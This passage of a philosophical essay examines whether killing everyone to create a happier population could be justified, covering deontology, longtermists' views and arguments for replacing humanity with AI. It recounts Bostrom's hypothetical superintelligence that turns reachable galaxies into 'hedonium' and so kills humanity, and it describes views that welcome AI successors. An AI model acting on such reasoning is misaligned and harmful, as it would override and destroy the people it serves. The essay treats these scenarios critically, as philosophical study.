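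A theory that only adds up respected or violated rights can recommend killing everyone, with or without a replacement. If the aim is to have as many respected rights as possible, the physicist should probably flip the switch. If the aim is to have as few violations as possible, the physicist should leave the switch alone, but Smart's ruler should use the weapon. For example, if 10¹⁶ people would live on Earth in the future, as in Bostrom's estimate, and murderers would kill more than about one in a million of them, then killing everyone now would reduce the number of murders.

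### What a constraint forbids

A moral constraint forbids each person to kill, even when killing would lead to fewer deaths or fewer murders overall. Deontologists are philosophers who believe in such constraints. In *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, Johnson (2019) uses the example of Leona, a surgeon with five dying patients who need transplants and a healthy patient in for a check-up. Leona is not permitted to kill the healthy patient, even though that patient's organs would save the other five.

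One common explanation is that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Philippa Foot distinguished starting a harmful sequence of events from letting one continue. Starting one violates a person's right to be left alone, while letting one continue at most violates a right to be helped, which Foot thought less important. Frances Kamm appeals instead to the status of persons. She argues that we are more inviolable, and so have greater dignity, if there are more circumstances in which others may not harm us. A rule that let Leona kill one patient to save five would lower everyone's status, including that of the five.

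These explanations fit the black hole case even better than Leona's. If Leona refuses, five people die whom she could have saved, and they might complain that she cared too much about avoiding wrongdoing herself. But if the physicist refuses, the new universe never exists, so nobody in it dies or goes without help. A right is a claim that a particular person has against others, and people who never exist have no claims. So the physicist can refuse without doing harm or allowing it.

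A deontologist can object to killing everyone to create a better world without accepting the strict person-affecting view, on which creating happy people does no good. McMahan thinks there is a moral reason to create people who will live well, but that it is much weaker than the reason not to kill someone. He compares saving a 20-year-old who would then live to 80 with creating a person who would live to 60. Both choices add 60 years of good life, but it is hard to believe that the reasons for them are equally strong.

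However, a weaker reason can still outweigh a stronger one if it applies to enough people. McMahan admits that if only the strength of reasons mattered, killing one person could be right when it enabled a very large number of better-off people to exist. This is one of his reasons for rejecting utilitarianism. He thinks the best way to deny that persons are replaceable is to accept constraints against killing people who haven't made themselves liable to it, as an attacker might. Under such a constraint, we can have a real reason to create people without being permitted to kill for it, just as the good a charity could do with your neighbour's savings doesn't permit you to steal them.

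### Can happy strangers meet a threshold?

An absolute constraint against killing innocent people would forbid killing everyone, however good the outcome, but few people accept its implications. Johnson imagines that a series of nuclear devices is about to kill everyone between Washington and Boston. Janik can stop them only by killing an innocent bystander, because the detonator is hidden in the bystander's body. An absolutist must say that Janik should let millions die. Threshold deontologists, also called moderate deontologists, think constraints give way when enough is at stake. On their view, Janik may kill the bystander, although Leona may not kill her patient.

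Using Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, if the physicist's new universe had a billion times as many, it would contain 10²⁵ lives. That is more than a quadrillion for each of the eight billion people killed. In another version of Janik's case, killing one person saves about 10,000. If creating a life counted as much as saving one, the new universe would pass any threshold that Janik could pass. Even if creating a life counted for only a millionth as much, the new universe would be equivalent to saving a billion lives for each person killed.

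So the exact threshold hardly matters. The main question is whether creating people can count towards it at all, and the answer depends on why constraints have thresholds.

One reason to allow breaking a constraint is to prevent disasters. Cook, who defends moderate deontology, presents it as a response to the charge that absolutists allow moral catastrophes that breaking a constraint would have prevented. The physicist can't easily appeal to this reason. On some definitions based on expected value, not creating the universe would be an existential catastrophe, but a very strange one, because nothing would happen to anybody.

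Johnson gives a different reason, based on respect for persons. She thinks respect requires us not only to leave people alone but also to acknowledge everyone our choice will affect, by giving their lives a real role in our decision. If nothing that happened to the 10,000 could change what Janik ought to do, she argues, it would be insincere to say he had taken them into account. A threshold lets their dignity affect what he ought to do, but the threshold stays high because what we do matters more than what we allow.

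All of Johnson's examples involve saving people who already exist, and her argument is hard to extend to creating new people. If Janik refuses to kill, he may have failed to respect 10,000 people, but if the physicist refuses, there is nobody in the new universe to disrespect. Johnson's kind of threshold deontologist can therefore allow Janik to kill and still forbid the physicist from doing so, without saying how many lives are enough to justify killing.

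The question is harder for other threshold deontologists. Some might say that dignity and well-being are separate values, and that a constraint gives way when enough total well-being is at stake. The well-being in the new universe would then seem to count. Johnson doubts this version for other reasons. She thinks it comes close to weighing reasons as a consequentialist does, and makes it unclear how we still respect a victim whose dignity has been outweighed.

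McMahan's position also leaves the question open. He thinks no constraint is absolute, so he accepts that replacing a person could in principle be permissible in extreme conditions. He suggests it may be enough that this is never permissible in practice. That is a sensible answer for real physicists, but Schwitzgebel's thought experiment is about as extreme as conditions can get. Anyone who thinks flipping the switch would be wrong even there needs a stronger constraint than McMahan's, or a threshold for overriding it that creating people can't meet.

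The second option, on which only benefits to people who will exist anyway can meet a threshold, has a drawback. Suppose a disease is about to make everyone on Earth infertile without otherwise harming them, and the only way to stop it is to kill one innocent person. All of humanity's future generations would not count toward the threshold. The case for killing would have to rest on the sadness of the last people alive and the hardship of growing old with nobody younger to help.

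Many people would think the future generations matter too, and perhaps matter most. But if the existence of 10¹⁶ future people can help to justify killing one person, why can't the existence of 10²⁵ help to justify killing eight billion? One possible answer, suggested by Frick's view, is that the reason to stop the disease is to continue humanity, not to add happy lives. A threshold deontologist who gave this answer could kill to preserve humanity but not to replace it.

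Threshold deontologists can, however, accept sacrificing the Earth in some cases. If a billion inhabited worlds already existed and would be destroyed unless we gave up ours, refusing would allow an enormous number of people to die, so most threshold deontologists would probably have to permit the sacrifice, and some would require it.

Even if killing everyone were permitted, the physicist might still owe the victims something. Johnson distinguishes violating a constraint, which is wrong, from infringing it, which can be permissible. She thinks that even when Janik is right to kill the bystander, he should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls tragic-remorse, a mixture of guilt, shame, anguish and pride. We would expect him to mourn and find some way to honour the person he killed. For Johnson, this shows that the constraint still applies and that the victim was not merely a resource.

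The physicist would have very little time to feel remorse, and nobody would be left to mourn, make amends or remember the dead. This can't make the act wrong on Johnson's view, because she says an infringement can be permissible even if the person who commits it never feels the appropriate remorse. But it does remove almost every way of showing respect for the victims afterwards.

### Longtermists who accept constraints

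In *The Black Hole Objection to Longtermism and Consequentialism*, Schwitzgebel applies his objection even to longtermists who aren't consequentialists, because the long-term goods are so much larger than the short-term ones. They are larger, but a constraint against killing limits what we may do to promote either kind of good, and isn't itself a short-term good to be weighed against the long-term ones. Schwitzgebel's conclusion follows only if we also assume that enough good can override the constraint.

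Greaves and MacAskill, two of longtermism's leading defenders, don't assume that a better outcome would make killing everyone permissible. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), they argue that we ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, there are no serious constraints against it, and any personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They think many decisions about careers and charitable giving meet these conditions. Flipping the switch clearly doesn't meet the last two. Their principle also allows that some acts, perhaps including torture, are wrong however much good they would do.

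In a footnote, they ask whether their argument could justify atrocities, such as the use of the guillotine in the French Revolution if it helped to bring about liberal democracy. They think not, for two reasons. First, there is nearly always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good without breaking a serious constraint, and France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. This reason doesn't apply to the physicist, because Schwitzgebel stipulates that any other way of creating the universe is very unlikely. Second, it is much more plausible that constraints this serious are absolute or nearly so. This reason does apply to the physicist, so a longtermist who accepts it can refuse to flip the switch.

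Schwitzgebel's claim fits an earlier version of Greaves and MacAskill's argument better. Mogensen writes in *Staking Our Future* that this version appealed to the principle that constraints tend to be insignificant when the stakes are high. If so, the constraint against killing would presumably be insignificant when the stakes are a billion times the value of the Earth's future. Mogensen rejects the principle, and Greaves and MacAskill's later paper uses a weaker one.

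But Greaves and MacAskill still think a plausible moral theory must become more like consequentialism as the stakes rise. They cite the common objection to Kant, who believed you shouldn't lie even to save a friend's life. A longtermist who accepts this objection has to explain why killing, or at least killing everyone, is different.

Greaves and MacAskill also argue against the explanation that helped the threshold deontologist, which is that good consequences that depend on changing who comes into existence can't override other moral considerations. They say this would undermine the duty to fight climate change, because most of its victims haven't been born yet and any serious climate policy will affect which people are born.

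This reply shows that the well-being of future people can create duties, including expensive ones, but not that it can permit killing. A government may tax its citizens to prevent floods in 2150, but most of us would say that it may not kill them for that purpose, let alone to create extra people. So a longtermist can agree with Greaves and MacAskill about climate change and still deny that creating people could ever justify the physicist's act.

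Schwitzgebel is therefore right about some non-consequentialist longtermists, but not all. In an online discussion of his paper, Knutsson similarly said that the question of replacement also arises for non-consequentialists who think that killing is sometimes right for a greater goal and that the far future matters enormously. These people need to explain why the new universe isn't a great enough goal, unless they believe the constraint is absolute.

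### If almost everyone agreed

That discussion began when richard_ngo (2019) asked, in *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, whether utilitarians accept what their theory implies about *Suboptimal Earth*. Carl Shulman, who isn't a utilitarian, rejected such replacements mainly on contractarian grounds, which concern what people could agree to. Another commenter, Wei Dai, described a case that seems to avoid this objection. In it, almost all humans have become utilitarians and have settled the whole universe, and someone invents a technology that can replace them with beings of greater well-being. He said that utilitarianism endorses humans voluntarily replacing themselves.

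The commenter MichaelStJules found this much less repugnant, because these people would be acting on their own beliefs and wouldn't necessarily be harming anyone else. He thought it would be worse to object to an outcome that everyone accepted, since the objector would in effect be putting their own views above everyone else's.

If he is right, most of what disturbs us about the original case is that the physicist kills people who haven't agreed to die. Deontologists can easily explain this, because people can often waive their rights. Utilitarians can explain it only through the effects of ignoring people's wishes, such as fear and conflict, and a switch that kills everyone quickly has few such effects. Knutsson pointed out in the discussion that utilitarianism applies to all agents, not just those who believe it. If replacing everyone would have the best results, the theory implies that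 doing so is right whether everyone agrees or refuses.

Wei Dai's case doesn't quite remove the problem of consent, because someone can believe a moral theory without agreeing to die for it. A physicist who learned that everyone on Earth was a utilitarian would still have to ask for their consent. Ngo observed that people have personal preferences as well as moral ones, so someone can count as a utilitarian and still often act on the personal ones.

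Wei Dai also said "almost all" humans, and the rest matter. If 99.9% of the people on Earth agreed to the black hole, eight million would not. His technology could perhaps replace only the volunteers, but the switch would kill everyone. Young children and other animals can't consent. Parents can consent to an operation that their child needs, but it is hard to see how they could consent to the child's death for the benefit of strangers in another universe. It may therefore be impossible for everyone the switch would kill to agree to it.

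Suppose, though, that the only beings left on Earth were adults who understood the choice and freely agreed to be killed. If people can give up their right to life, the physicist would not violate anyone's rights, and the constraint against killing would probably no longer apply. The remaining objections would concern the loss of humanity itself. Living people can't simply waive Cohen's reason to keep what is valuable or Frick's reason to sustain humanity, because these reasons aren't claims that they hold. Someone who believes we owe it to our ancestors to continue what they began would also object that those ancestors haven't agreed.

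These objections are much weaker than an objection to mass murder. They might show that the volunteers were making a terrible mistake, but not that anyone should force them to go on living or to have children. We can similarly think that a martyr who dies willingly for a false religion has died for nothing, even though nobody wronged them. A utilitarian would answer that the volunteers' deaths wouldn't be wasted, because they would help to create a universe full of happy people. The two sides would then disagree only about whether the new universe was worth the loss of the old world, and no longer about killing.

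## What do existential-risk thinkers say about deliberate catastrophe?

No leading writer on existential risk seems to have replied to the black hole case. None appears among the commenters under *The Black Hole Objection to Longtermism and Consequentialism*, and the best-known books by Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill came out before it. But they and their colleagues have discussed an AI that kills everyone to produce more pleasure, a dictator who replaces humanity, and a real fraud that some people blamed on their ideas. We can infer something from these discussions about what they would say to the physicist, though often less than it first seems.

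### One galaxy for us

Bostrom comes closest to the black hole case in *Superintelligence* (pp. 219–220), in a passage that Häggström (2014) quotes at length in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. Bostrom imagines that we build a superintelligent AI and tell it to do whatever is morally right. Suppose it discovers that an act is right only if no other act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. It might then turn every galaxy it can reach into "hedonium", matter organised to produce as much pleasure as possible. We would probably all die, because human brains are an inefficient way of producing pleasure.

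Bostrom doesn't like this sacrifice, and suggests setting aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way. A hundred billion other galaxies would still become hedonium, while humans and other animals could flourish in the preserve for billions of years. He would be inclined to prefer this even if morality required converting everything. He admits that someone with this preference doesn't always put morality first, but thinks the preference is "consistent with placing great weight on morality".

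Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk, shares the preference but doubts this last claim. He thinks what happens in other galaxies is irrelevant, because the choice affects only the Milky Way. Sparing our galaxy might mean that 10²⁴ beings live well there instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If the AI is right about morality, sparing it would be far worse than every other immoral act in history. He compares Bostrom's talk of fractions to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive.

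The passage's relevance to the switch depends on this disagreement. Measured as a fraction, the loss from Bostrom's preserve is about a hundred-billionth of the available good. Refusing to flip the switch loses a whole universe, which is about half of the available good if our own universe is just as full of life. So Bostrom's argument, which relies on how little we would lose by sparing humanity, doesn't give the physicist a reason to refuse.

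Häggström prefers to measure in absolute terms, and by that measure the preserve is the more extreme choice. On his figures, it gives up 10²¹ times as many lives as it keeps, whereas a physicist who refuses gives up only a billion times as much value as he or she keeps. Someone who would accept the first loss can hardly call the second too large. But Bostrom reasons in fractions, so we can't infer from this passage that he would leave the switch alone.

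### A dictator who could replace everyone

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written several papers with Bostrom, appealed to the same page of *Superintelligence* in September 2019 when answering richard_ngo's question about *Suboptimal Earth*, Simon Knutsson's case in which someone kills everyone and creates happier beings in their place. Shulman wrote that he was more sympathetic to consequentialism than the vast majority of people, but wasn't a utilitarian and rejected the replacement.

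His main reason was contractarian, but he also mentioned common sense and pluralism, the view that several moral considerations matter and no single one should decide everything. He thought these objections greatly outweighed the utilitarian case. He said it would be "ludicrously monomaniacal and overconfident" not to leave existing beings one galaxy, or even one solar system, out of billions of galaxies.

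Shulman also gave an argument that a convinced utilitarian could accept. If a person would kill everyone whenever the calculation favoured it, other people will fight that person instead of cooperating. Utilitarians would therefore achieve more by changing their ideology and binding themselves in advance not to do such things. For example, no government would knowingly give control of a powerful accelerator to a physicist who was willing to destroy the Earth. A utilitarian who wanted to do good with the accelerator would have a reason to become someone who would refuse to destroy the Earth, and to convince others of it.

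Knutsson replied with a harder case, in which the leader of a totalitarian society is powerful enough to ignore what anybody else wants and has the technology to kill and replace everyone, or everyone except a few like-minded allies. Such a leader would gain little from cooperating, because he can take whatever he wants. Knutsson also doubted that people can reliably bind themselves, and pointed out that it wouldn't be enough for most of them to do so. He questioned whether it would be best for a ruthless dictator who has never made any such commitment, and could now replace everyone, to start making one.

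Shulman answered that a dictator who controls one planet still has practical reasons for restraint. The dictator might be living in a computer simulation run to learn about other civilisations. His decision might be evidence of what dictators on other planets will do, including those with other ideologies. He might also meet aliens one day. But Shulman accepted that Knutsson could stipulate that none of these reasons applied, and that the dictator would then commit atrocities.

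Shulman took this as a reason for everyone else to stop such a person or ideology from gaining so much power while they still can. He thought the reason applied even more strongly to negative utilitarianism, which gives no intrinsic value to anyone's life, even if they value it themselves. A utilitarian who can't change his own psychology can still visibly avoid seeking unaccountable power, transfer power to people with less radical views, or make himself answerable to them.

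Knutsson objected that the dictator might not be very likely to be in a simulation, and that new discoveries about the universe might show that distant agents aren't so important. Killing everyone could then become the best option again. A utilitarian who relied on these considerations would be making our survival depend on very speculative reasoning.

Other participants weren't sure what Shulman was defending. Magnus Vinding noted that a pure utilitarian can't use the contractarian reply. Brian Tomasik suggested that even a pure utilitarian should care about contractarian thinking in almost any practical situation. Shulman agreed with Tomasik, but said he would still want to leave some space for existing beings even if no practical considerations applied. Ngo then asked how he decided when contractarian intuitions should outweigh consequentialist ones, which is a hard question for any pluralist.

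Shulman's answers apply only partly to the black hole case. Like Bostrom, he stresses that the gain would be small as a proportion of the whole, but the switch offers a much larger gain. His contractarian objection and his advice about power apply more directly. Hardly anyone on Earth would agree to let a physicist kill them, and Howard, the commenter under Schwitzgebel's post who worried about the Earth's art and literature, also asked why a "mere physicist" should decide this instead of the United Nations or a committee. Shulman would presumably add that the safety protocols Schwitzgebel expects on later projects should already have existed.

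One commenter in the discussion, Halstead, did not reject the replacement. He said that utilitarians would inevitably accept it, and that our horror at particular cases is weak evidence against a theory. He thinks many moral intuitions, such as the incest taboo, exist because they helped our ancestors survive. He would rather test the premises that lead to utilitarianism, such as the claims that only subjective experience matters and that personal identity doesn't. On personal identity, he asks why it would be bad if you were vaporised in your sleep and a perfect clone appeared a millisecond later.

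But the clone would have your memories and continue your plans and friendships, so someone could agree with Halstead about the clone and still object to the switch.

### What MacAskill and Ord say about harmful means

MacAskill has rejected the idea that the ends always justify the means. Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, cites an August 2022 tweet in which MacAskill endorsed "moral side-constraints (don't violate people's rights!)". Bramble, a critic of longtermism, adds that Ord and other longtermists hold similar views.

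Three months after that tweet, Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX collapsed. Bankman-Fried, who had accepted Tyler Cowen's double-or-nothing bet with the Earth, was a major donor to effective altruism, which MacAskill and Ord had helped start. FTX had used its customers' deposits to support his trading company, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. In *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill wrote that if the reports were true, the people involved had entirely abandoned the movement's principles. He said that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning, and that people who think they are the exception are duping themselves.

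MacAskill also pointed to his book *What We Owe the Future*, which argues that calculations in favour of harmful acts are almost never correct in practice, and that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would lead to the best outcome. The first reason wouldn't apply to a physicist whose calculation was correct, but the second would.

The Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* reports that some people found MacAskill's response odd. He describes effective altruists as using reason and evidence to work out how to do as much good as possible, and then acting on the results. On that description, it is unclear why they shouldn't break a moral rule when reason and evidence favour breaking it. If they should, Bankman-Fried's only mistake would be doing so ineptly.

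MacAskill can answer that constraints limit how we may pursue an aim, as they do for Leona the surgeon. But then the constraint has to come from outside the aim of doing good, so an effective altruist who doesn't already accept it won't find it in that aim.

It is also unclear how strict MacAskill's constraint is. In a 2017 article about harmful jobs, he and Benjamin Todd suggested that extremely good ends might justify seriously harmful means in some extraordinary circumstances, and the physicist's circumstances are about as extraordinary as possible. MacAskill's paper with Greaves suggests that constraints against atrocities are absolute or nearly so, which is better evidence that he would refuse to flip the switch.

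In *The Precipice*, Ord writes that when something immensely important is at stake and others are slow to act, people feel justified in doing whatever it takes to succeed. He says that those who want to protect humanity must never give in to this temptation, because one person acting without integrity could discredit the whole cause.

He returned to the subject in a 2023 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that even if FTX had saved itself by using its customers' money for one more trade, doing so would still have been illegal and, he thought, immoral. He also suggested treating virtue as a number that multiplies the rest of a person's impact. For most people this number would lie between −1 and +1, while other factors might vary by thousands. Someone whose other factors multiply their impact by 10,000 but whose virtue is −0.5 would therefore do 5,000 units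 of harm.

The interview covers three of Ord's arguments against sacrificing everything to one goal. If we optimise too hard for one thing, we tend to lose other things we forgot to include. People with different moral views can also gain by compromising with each other. Finally, a consequentialist can judge character and motives, as well as acts, by their effects. Ord thinks this helps explain why even utilitarianism doesn't recommend wild behaviour.

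Some of these arguments give the physicist little reason to refuse, because if the Earth is gone, there is no cause left whose reputation could suffer and nobody left to compromise with. The argument about optimising too hard still applies, because a physicist who considers only the total amount of good may have left out something important. So does Ord's remark about FTX, since he thought the conduct was wrong even if it succeeded.

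### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom has also given a general reason to distrust people who act alone, even if they are neither dishonest nor cruel. In a 2016 paper, he, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose several people could each take an action that would affect everyone, and each decides independently whether it would be good. If even one of them thinks it would be, the action happens, so the decision tends to fall to whoever is most overoptimistic about it.

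For example, imagine that ten physicists each have a switch that would destroy the Earth and create a barren universe. Each physicist has a 95% chance of realising that it would be barren. The chance that all ten realise it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them destroys the Earth by mistake. With a hundred physicists, the chance is over 99%. But if ten physicists agreed to act only when a majority was in favour, at least six would have to make the same mistake, which has a chance of about one in 360,000.

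Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg conclude that people in this position should be less willing to act than their own judgement suggests. They might talk to the others first, let the group decide, or adjust for the fact that nobody else has acted. For example, suppose a universe is equally likely to be good or barren, and each physicist has a 95% chance of judging it correctly. A physicist who judges that it would be good should be 95% confident. If another physicist has refused, that confidence should fall to 50%, and after a second refusal, to 5%.

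This restrains a maximiser less than we might hope. If a good universe is worth a billion times the Earth's future and a barren one is worth nothing, a 5% chance of a good one is still well worth taking. The physicist would need to learn of nine refusals before sparing the Earth. One refusal would be enough if the bad possibility were a universe of suffering on the same scale.

The example also assumes that people make mistakes independently. Physicists who had studied the same false theory might all make the same error, and so might committee members who shared a mistaken view of ethics. A vote wouldn't provide much protection in those cases.

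The curse may still apply even though Schwitzgebel's physicist is the only person with a switch, because other people may have had similar opportunities on earlier projects or may have them later. If anyone ever learned to make universes cheaply and some of the methods were dangerous, more people could act alone, and the chance that one of them would make a terrible mistake would rise.

### Killing some people to save the rest

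Most people who worry about existential-risk thinking fear that someone will do something monstrous to save humanity, not that someone will replace it. Häggström gives an example in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, which a commenter quotes in the forum thread *Is existential risk a useless category?* The head of the CIA tells the American president that a lunatic in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to wipe out humanity. Nobody knows who or where the lunatic is. A president who took Bostrom's arithmetic seriously might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

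Häggström finds it hard to fault Bostrom's reasoning in the abstract. But he is extremely uneasy at the thought of politicians taking it literally as a guide to policy, because it reminds him of people who justified genocide as a step towards utopia.

On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, removing a one-in-a-million risk would save ten billion lives on average. Germany has about 83 million people, so the president's attack would save about 120 lives for each person it killed. The argument for the attack depends entirely on counting people who haven't been born. If the president counted only people alive today, the attack would save 8,000 lives on average and kill 83 million.

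A threshold deontologist could reject the attack even while counting future people. In the version of Johnson's case discussed earlier, Janik may kill one person to save about 10,000, but the attack would save only 120 in expectation for each person killed. If the lunatic had a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, however, the attack would save about 120,000 for each person killed, which is above that threshold.

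A maximiser would probably reject the attack too, because nuclear war could itself cause our extinction. If the attack raised that risk by more than one in a million, which seems very likely, it would do more harm than good by the president's own standard. Knutsson's complaint also applies here, since this reason for rejecting the attack depends on the dangers of nuclear weapons rather than the value of German lives. If the president had a quiet poison that affected only Germany, the calculation might favour using it.

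Bostrom has defended some uses of force to reduce existential risk. In *Existential Risks*, he says that a powerful state or group of states may, as a last resort, need to pre-emptively violate another country's sovereignty to prevent an existential catastrophe. Force against people who are building a doomsday weapon resembles self-defence, and many moral views permit it. Häggström's case is very different because almost everyone in Germany would be innocent.

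### Starting a war to teach a lesson

Schwitzgebel has invented an even stranger justification for nuclear war. Longtermists often say that humanity doesn't take existential risk seriously, and they generally think a nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone. A war might therefore be a good way to frighten the survivors into being more careful.

Schwitzgebel imagines an all-out war that has a 5% chance of destroying humanity. If humanity survives, it becomes more cautious, which lowers its risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century for the next 10,000 years. Its chance of surviving that whole period is 14.0% with the war (0.95 × 0.981¹⁰⁰) and 13.3% without it (0.98¹⁰⁰). Schwitzgebel adds that it might be best to start the war soon, because weapons may be more powerful in a hundred years and humanity might then have only a 75% chance of surviving the war.

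He isn't recommending this. He thinks we can easily make up stories about how our actions will affect the very distant future, and attach numbers to them, but have no good way to find out which are true. We tend to believe the ones that please us or capture our imagination. In his view, the claim that research on existential risk is the best thing we can do for the world a billion years from now is no more plausible than the claim that causing a catastrophe is.

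He tells a second story about dolphins, in which humanity dies out peacefully because people stop having children. Suppose a year of life on Earth is worth 1 with humans and other thriving species, 0.01 with the other species but no humans, and 0.005 after humans have ruined the planet. The next billion years will then be worth about 5 million if we are going to destroy ourselves in 10,000 years anyway, but 10 million if we die out now and leave the planet in good condition.

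Both stories are sensitive to their assumptions. In the first, the survivors have to remain more cautious for just over 5,000 years before the benefit makes up for the initial 5% risk. That is roughly as long as writing has existed, and it is hard to believe that fear of a single war would last so long. In the second, even a 0.5% chance that humans flourish for the whole billion years is enough to make survival the better option. Schwitzgebel anticipates this objection and replies that if we died out, a gentler species might evolve and last longer than we would. Someone could dispute that too, and the argument could continue indefinitely without establishing which story is true.

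A longtermist who accepts moral constraints can refuse to start the war without settling any of this, but one who relies only on expected value has to show that the numbers are wrong. That isn't difficult for Schwitzgebel's war, because he chose the numbers to make a point. It would be much harder if a government had chosen them after years of secret research and the people about to die couldn't check them.

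### Does the reasoning invite atrocities?

The philosopher Émile Torres, who used to write as Phil Torres, is the best-known critic to say that longtermism could justify deliberate catastrophe. In a short book, Torres argued that longtermists would have to be willing to commit horrendous acts, such as destroying Germany, if this would prevent extinction. *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Torres 2022) calls the outlook a disturbing secular religion that seems to address humanity's deepest problems but really justifies the preferences of elites.

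In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Belfield (2021) replies that people have long made this objection to every form of consequentialism. Consequentialists have standard answers to it, such as disputing the hypothetical case or pointing out that other moral views have the same implication. Belfield adds that longtermism doesn't have to be utilitarian, and that it is odd to accuse people of favouring mass murder when they give such high priority to peace and disarmament.

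The point about disarmament is good evidence of what longtermists want, but Torres's charge is about what their principles would permit in an emergency. An objection can be old and apply to many theories and still be correct. Belfield's strongest point is about utilitarianism, since a longtermist who accepts a strict constraint against killing isn't committed to bombing Germany.

Defenders of longtermism also complain that Torres quotes people out of context. For example, Bostrom said only that standard utilitarians should rank existential risk above everything else, and he isn't one himself. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres answers one of these defenders, Avital Balwit, point by point and says she gets almost everything wrong. Whoever is right about the quotations, a reader could still take Bostrom's conclusion literally and forget that it was meant only for standard utilitarians, which is close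 to what Häggström fears.

kbog (2020), in *Response to recent criticisms of EA "longtermist" thinking*, defends longtermism in more detail. Someone who refuses to harm a few people to save many others today will also refuse to do it for people in the future. Someone who would do it for the future would also do it today, if enough lives were at stake. The disagreement is therefore about consequentialism and not about how far ahead we should look.

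kbog considers a person who wouldn't kill one to save five but would kill one to save 10,000. Such a person might find that only the long term offers benefits large enough to justify killing. kbog replies that this is just a fact about which situations arise, and that the same person would also have to kill if a short-term emergency were large enough. That is true, but which situations arise matters a great deal. Chances to save 10,000 living people by killing one are extremely rare. If 10¹⁶ future lives count, anyone who believes they can reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million will think that they have found one.

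One commenter, weeatquince, argued that people who justified horrendous acts in the past often appealed to a possible future utopia, so we should be wary of arguments that do the same. kbog answered that nearly every reformer has appealed to a better future too, and that hatred of outsiders has caused more atrocities than utopian hopes have. This is a fair reply to the question of whether hoping for a wonderful future makes people dangerous. It is less helpful to someone who is already thinking of killing for one. The relevant comparison for that person is with people who killed for a utopia, whose record is terrible, rather than with everyone who hoped for one.

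People sympathetic to longtermism have noticed the problem too. *The Astronomical Sacrifice Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a superintelligence that could secure humanity's future with embryos or digital minds, so the people now alive would no longer be necessary. A total utilitarian might have to sacrifice these people if their interests conflicted with those of future generations. The post says there is something abhorrent about this, and asks whether making the long-term future go as well as possible can still be the right aim in such a case.

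Bramble thinks longtermism is mistaken even if it never permits anyone to do harm. He denies that adding happy beings makes the world better in itself. He imagines a wand that would create trillions of them in a part of the universe too remote for anyone to visit, and doesn't think you would do anything bad by putting the wand down and getting on with your life. If he is right, the physicist has no reason to flip the switch, and we don't need a constraint to explain why it would be wrong.

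kbog ends with a plea to stop arguing about fantastic dilemmas. Stoics don't ask whether they would destroy an innocent country to save Stoic philosophy, and kbog thinks that effective altruism could be a practical outlook of the same kind. This is reasonable advice for someone choosing a career or a charity. But Stoics don't multiply tiny probabilities by 10¹⁶ lives to decide what to do. People who do need to know when to stop trusting the answer, and extreme cases are one of the few ways to find out before the decision is real.

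## Is replacing humanity with AI the same trade?

Some philosophers and AI researchers think humanity should eventually give way to artificial beings with better lives than ours. This resembles the physicist's trade in that humanity ends and a happier population takes its place. However, most defenders of replacement by AI don't want to kill anybody, and it could happen gradually and in our own universe.

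### The case for stepping aside

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, makes the most careful argument for replacing humanity with AI. He assumes we will be able to build artificial minds with any morally important feature of natural minds, including consciousness and the capacity for love. He also assumes it will be fairly easy to leave out our faults, such as cruelty, desires we can't satisfy, and bodies that deteriorate with age.

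Shiller's main principle is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist. Most people already accept something similar about harm. They think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by warming the planet, even though different people will be born if we stop. Shiller finds it hard to accept a duty not to make the future worse without also accepting a duty to make it better. When our choices determine who will exist, a worse future isn't worse for any particular person, so the duty to avoid it must concern how well off people are overall. It is then unclear why we wouldn't also have a duty to make people better off overall.

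Land, energy and raw materials are limited. Shiller concludes that once artificial beings could live significantly better lives than humans and use these resources more efficiently, we should bring about our own extinction and leave the resources to them. People could have artificial children instead of human ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. He rules out force and suicide. He doesn't claim that anyone should stop other people from having children, only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

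He answers several objections. If struggle and imperfection make life more meaningful, we could give the new beings the best possible mixture of both. Medicine might one day cure our faults, but he thinks starting afresh would probably be easier, and humans would still need a lot of food and space. Someone might want to keep us for the sake of diversity, but artificial beings could differ from one another far more than we do, and we could keep a "token number" of humans.

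Shiller's argument needs weaker assumptions than the physicist's. He only has to claim that if we are going to create somebody, we should create whoever would have the better life, not that adding happy people makes the world better. People with wide person-affecting views agree, so they would have you create Thornley's Bobby instead of Amy. But Shiller's principle doesn't help the physicist, because the switch would take everything from everyone alive today. Shiller says the principle supports extinction only if it can happen in relative comfort.

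Torbjörn Tännsjö reaches a similar conclusion in a passage that Knutsson translates. Tännsjö says our deaths are useful because they make room for people "who can see the world with new, fresh eyes". If wiser, more peaceful and more innovative beings could replace us, he thinks that clearly we should step down for them too. He guesses that genetically improved beings will come first and artificial intelligences later, and he imagines a starry sky in which every light is "a blissful robot".

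The comparison with old people making way for the young works well for gradual replacement but badly for the switch, which would kill the young as well. Knutsson points out that a negative utilitarian could also use Tännsjö's language and ask why we shouldn't step down, leaving nobody in our place, to spare the victims of future torture.

Dietrich says more bluntly in *After The Humans Are Gone* that building intelligent machines and then bringing about our own extinction would be the best thing that could happen, both for us and for other living things.

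### Researchers who welcome successors

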